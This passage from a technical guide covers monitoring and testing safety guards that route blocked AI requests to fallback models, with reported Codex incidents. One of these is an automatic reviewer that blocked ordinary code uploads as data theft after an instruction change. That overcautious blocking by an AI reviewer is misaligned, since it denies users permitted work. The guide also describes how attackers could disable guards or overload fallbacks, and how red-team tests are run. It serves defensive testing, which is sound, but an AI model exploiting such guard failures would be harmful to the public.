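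### The gap between refusals and fallback answers

Anthropic recommends that developers log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, then set an alarm on the difference between the two counts. A growing difference means that blocked users are getting no answer.

Suppose the guard blocks 20,930 requests in a day and the fallback model answers 15,000 of them. The other 5,930, or 28% of blocked requests, get no answer. At most 950 of these are harmful, so between 4,980 and 5,930 legitimate requests go unanswered. This barely affects availability, which is still between 99.4% and 99.5% if all the fallback answers are usable.

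#### Counting correctly

Sticky routing can hide the gap. If users also send 9,000 follow-up messages that go straight to the fallback model, it gives 24,000 answers, 3,070 more than the number of refusals. The alarm then stays off even though 5,930 requests went unanswered. The developer has to leave follow-up messages out of the count. In Anthropic's usage record, these messages have an entry for the fallback model but none for the model the application requested.

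Developers can easily make two other counting mistakes with Anthropic's built-in fallback. If the fallback succeeds, the final response doesn't have the stop reason "refusal", so the developer must also count responses with a marker that records a switch between models, counting each response only once even if it passed through several models. If every model declines, the usage record still contains an entry for the last fallback model, so a developer who counts every such entry as an answer will count some refusals as successes.

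#### Finding the cause

Part of the gap may be intentional, because some categories have no fallback and a fallback model may rightly refuse. One field in Anthropic's refusals, the recommended model, helps distinguish these cases from faults. The 5,930 unanswered requests might divide as follows:

| Recommended-model field | Meaning | Requests |
|---|---|---:|
| Names a model | Anthropic skipped the fallback, for instance because it was overloaded | 3,900 |
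| Empty | The category has no fallback, or the fallback models also declined | 1,130 |
| Missing | The application didn't ask for a fallback | 900 |

The operator could fix the 3,900 by adding capacity or raising the rate limit. The 1,130 may need no change. The 900 point to a mistake in the application, perhaps in a retry handler or a background job. Anthropic advises developers to set the fallback on each request, because a shared on-off setting can become outdated and leave some requests without a fallback.

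Airbnb's assistant has a different kind of fallback, which writes a cautious reply when the normal process fails. It records the cause every time and separates technical failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action to offer, because different teams have to fix the two kinds.

#### When the gap alarm doesn't work

If the guard stops working on a fail-open service, refusals and new fallback answers both fall to zero, and so does the gap between them. If the guard starts blocking five times as many legitimate requests, both counts rise together until the fallback model runs out of capacity. The operator therefore needs separate alarms for missing verdicts and for sudden changes in the block rate.

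On a small service that redirects five requests a day, a broken fallback could go unnoticed for many hours. The operator can test the fallback every five minutes by sending a harmless request that is known to trigger the guard. These 288 daily tests would reveal a complete failure of that route within minutes.

### Running harmful inputs through the complete path

A labelled sample can measure wrong blocks well but is poor at measuring missed attacks. In the example, only 50 of the 979,070 allowed requests are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 40% chance of containing one. To measure missed attacks, testers have to send inputs they already know are harmful.

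Testing only the first guard gives a misleading result. Of 1,000 harmful test inputs, the guard in the example blocks 950 and misses 50, or 5%. If a second filter releases 10% of the blocked inputs, 95 more reach the strong model. The other 855 go to the fallback model. If it gives harmful help with one in ten, that adds about 86. Assuming the strong model answers everything it receives, the whole service gives harmful help with about 231 of the 1,000 inputs, or 23%.

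Testers should report the strong model's answers separately from the fallback model's, because the fallback model's answers may do less damage. They also have to read the answers, because a safety classifier may stop the strong model halfway through one, and the text the user has already received could be harmful.

The test set should include follow-up messages in redirected conversations, requests from subagents, retries and attacks spread over several messages. Testers should run the full set again with the guard stopped and with the fallback model at capacity, because attackers can cause both conditions. If none of 300 test inputs produces harmful help, the true rate for inputs of that kind could still be about 1%, and new attacks may succeed more often.

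Testing can also lead a provider to suspend the tester's access, which distorts the results. When OpenAI suspends access over suspicious cybersecurity traffic, requests return the error code "cyber_policy", according to a notice that a user quotes in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. A tester who counted these errors as successful blocks would overestimate the guard's effectiveness, since a real attacker could start again with a new account. Testers should get the provider's permission, use separate accounts and exclude results recorded after a suspension.

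### Five drills

Operators should run these drills on a separate copy of the service, because stopping a fail-open guard on live traffic would expose users and the public to the failure being tested. Recorded requests make good test traffic. Airbnb ran real requests through its new assistant while customers saw only the old one's replies. But recorded requests don't show how users would react to delays during the test, so operators also need simulated users who give up and retry.

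The numbers below are for the earlier service that receives 1,000 requests a second, blocks 2% of them and has a fallback model that can answer 40 a second.

| Drill | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Stop the guard | The backup guard takes over. If the operator stops that too, every request follows the chosen fail-open or fail-closed rule, and the missing-verdict alarm goes off. |
| Slow the guard past its time limit | Low-risk actions continue, payments wait for approval, and other customers' waiting times hardly change. |
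| Raise the block rate to 10% with false positives | The block-rate alarm goes off. The share answered by the intended model falls from 98% to 90%. Availability falls to 94% unless the fallback model has room for 100 requests a second. |
| Send the fallback model 100 requests a second | It answers 40 and the service refuses 60 immediately. The gap alarm goes off, and no blocked request returns to the strong model. |
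| Swap the priority labels | The service takes each customer's class from an authenticated identity, so protected requests still meet their deadlines. |

The operator should test several kinds of guard failure, since different code may handle each one. An expired key, a rate limit, an empty answer and a truncated answer could all produce different results.

Slowing the guard past its time limit tests the rule that let an agent submit a payment without review in the shopping-site experiment. A delay just under the limit is worth testing separately, because it can slow a job without any timeouts appearing in the operator's logs. If the limit is 5 seconds and each verdict takes 4.9, a job with 20 actions takes 98 seconds longer.

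The operator should test the system with false positives raised evenly across all subjects in one run and in a single subject in another. If biology questions make up 1% of traffic and the guard starts blocking all of them, the overall block rate rises by only about one percentage point, which an alarm for the whole service might miss. The operator should also check that repeated false positives don't cause the service to suspend the test user's account.

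After overloading the fallback model, the operator should return the load to 20 requests a second and time the recovery. If the simulated users' retries keep the model overloaded, the queue is too long or the retry limits are too loose.

The label drill repeats the fault from Tsai's test that made all five protected requests late. The operator can extend the drill by giving harmful inputs the highest priority, which may speed up the verdict but should not change it.

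Operators should repeat the relevant drills whenever they change the guard, its instructions, the router or either model.

### How users found faults in Codex

In February 2026, a customer found that Codex had sent requests to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this in a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The customer had been using Codex since the morning of 12 February, and in the afternoon the responses became much slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found an entry from 20:41 UTC that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered.

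Detection therefore took a few hours at most, but it depended on a user who noticed the change and knew how to investigate it. The problem came back after the customer had verified their identity with OpenAI. Verification was supposed to restore access to GPT-5.3-Codex, so the second episode was probably a mistake.

OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that its systems might occasionally flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security. It asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command, but didn't say how many users it had misrouted. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes an April report from a user whom the system flagged during routine work on a program's interface. OpenAI replied that such reports would help it tune the classifier. Reports can't show how common each type of error is, though they can reveal that it exists, because users who don't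 notice they've been rerouted won't report it.

A program that compared the requested model with the model that answered could have detected the February switch at the first response. Some mismatches were intentional for most users, but verified users were expected to have almost no cybersecurity reroutes, so a single mismatch for a verified user would have justified an investigation.

#### The July rollback

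The fault in July 2026 affected a different part of Codex. Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that version 0.144.0 of the command-line tool, released on 9 July, contained new instructions for Guardian, an automatic reviewer that checks the coding agent's actions. Guardian then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. On 13 July, OpenAI released version 0.144.2, which restored the earlier instructions.

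The release note, which Vaughan quotes, confirms that OpenAI rolled back a "prompting regression", meaning new instructions had made the reviewer worse. The note doesn't mention the blocked uploads, and Vaughan gives no error rate. The rollback did not include the classifier that reroutes requests to weaker models.

Users noticed because their uploads stopped, which is much easier to see than a weaker answer. The fix still took four days to release. The new instructions came with the tool, so developers probably had to update it to benefit. An operator in this position should break down its block rate by software version, because a fault in a new version may hardly affect the total while few people have installed it.

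Vaughan argues correctly that no test suite can guarantee that a change to a reviewer's instructions is an improvement, but running a short list of routine actions with the old and new instructions would probably have caught this fault. Uploading code is one of the most common things a coding agent does, so the list should have included it.

#### Account bans in October

In a later case, users waited two weeks for an explanation. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* gives 12 October 2026 as the date of the first reports that Codex users had lost their accounts over reverse engineering (taking software or a device apart to see how it works). On 26 October, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks mostly accidental. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* identifies the engineer as Tarun Gogineni and reports that he said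 OpenAI was fixing the problem. Neither article establishes how many bans were mistakes. A wrong ban is worse for users than a wrong reroute because they lose the whole service.

### What company-reported fallback rates cannot show

Figures such as Anthropic's 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks measure how often a company intervenes, not how many interventions were wrong, how many harmful requests got through or whether the fallback answers were useful. A fallback rate also leaves out customers who got a refusal because they had no fallback.

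The block rate can even improve because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose virologists send 10,000 of a million daily requests, and the guard blocks 6,000 of those and 20,930 requests overall. If half the virologists stop using the service, total blocks fall to 17,930 and the block rate falls from 2.1% to 1.8%, although the guard hasn't changed and still blocks 60% of the remaining virologists' requests.

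Outside testers can avoid this problem by sending the same questions every month from ordinary accounts. They could reuse the medical questions that Okonkwo and colleagues put to Fable 5. But a fixed set of questions doesn't represent real traffic. To estimate how many users a guard wrongly blocks, an independent reviewer also needs a random sample of blocked requests from the company's logs, with personal details removed.

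Testers may also need to check that the model named in the interface is the one answering. In August 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded and routed to the 5.5* complained that a smaller model was answering them while ChatGPT's label still named GPT-5.6 Sol. A reply said a team was looking into it. The users seem to have judged mainly by the quality of the answers, which is weak evidence, but the company's own label doesn't prove which model answered either.

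A fixed test can provide better evidence. Suppose the strong model gets 90% of a set of questions right and the weaker one gets 60%. On 50 questions, switching every request to the weaker model would lower the expected score from 45 to 30, a much larger drop than chance would explain. If the service misrouted only one request in ten, the expected score would be 43.5, well within normal variation. Detecting that misrouting reliably would take about 1,000 questions, but the company could find it by comparing two fields in its own logs.
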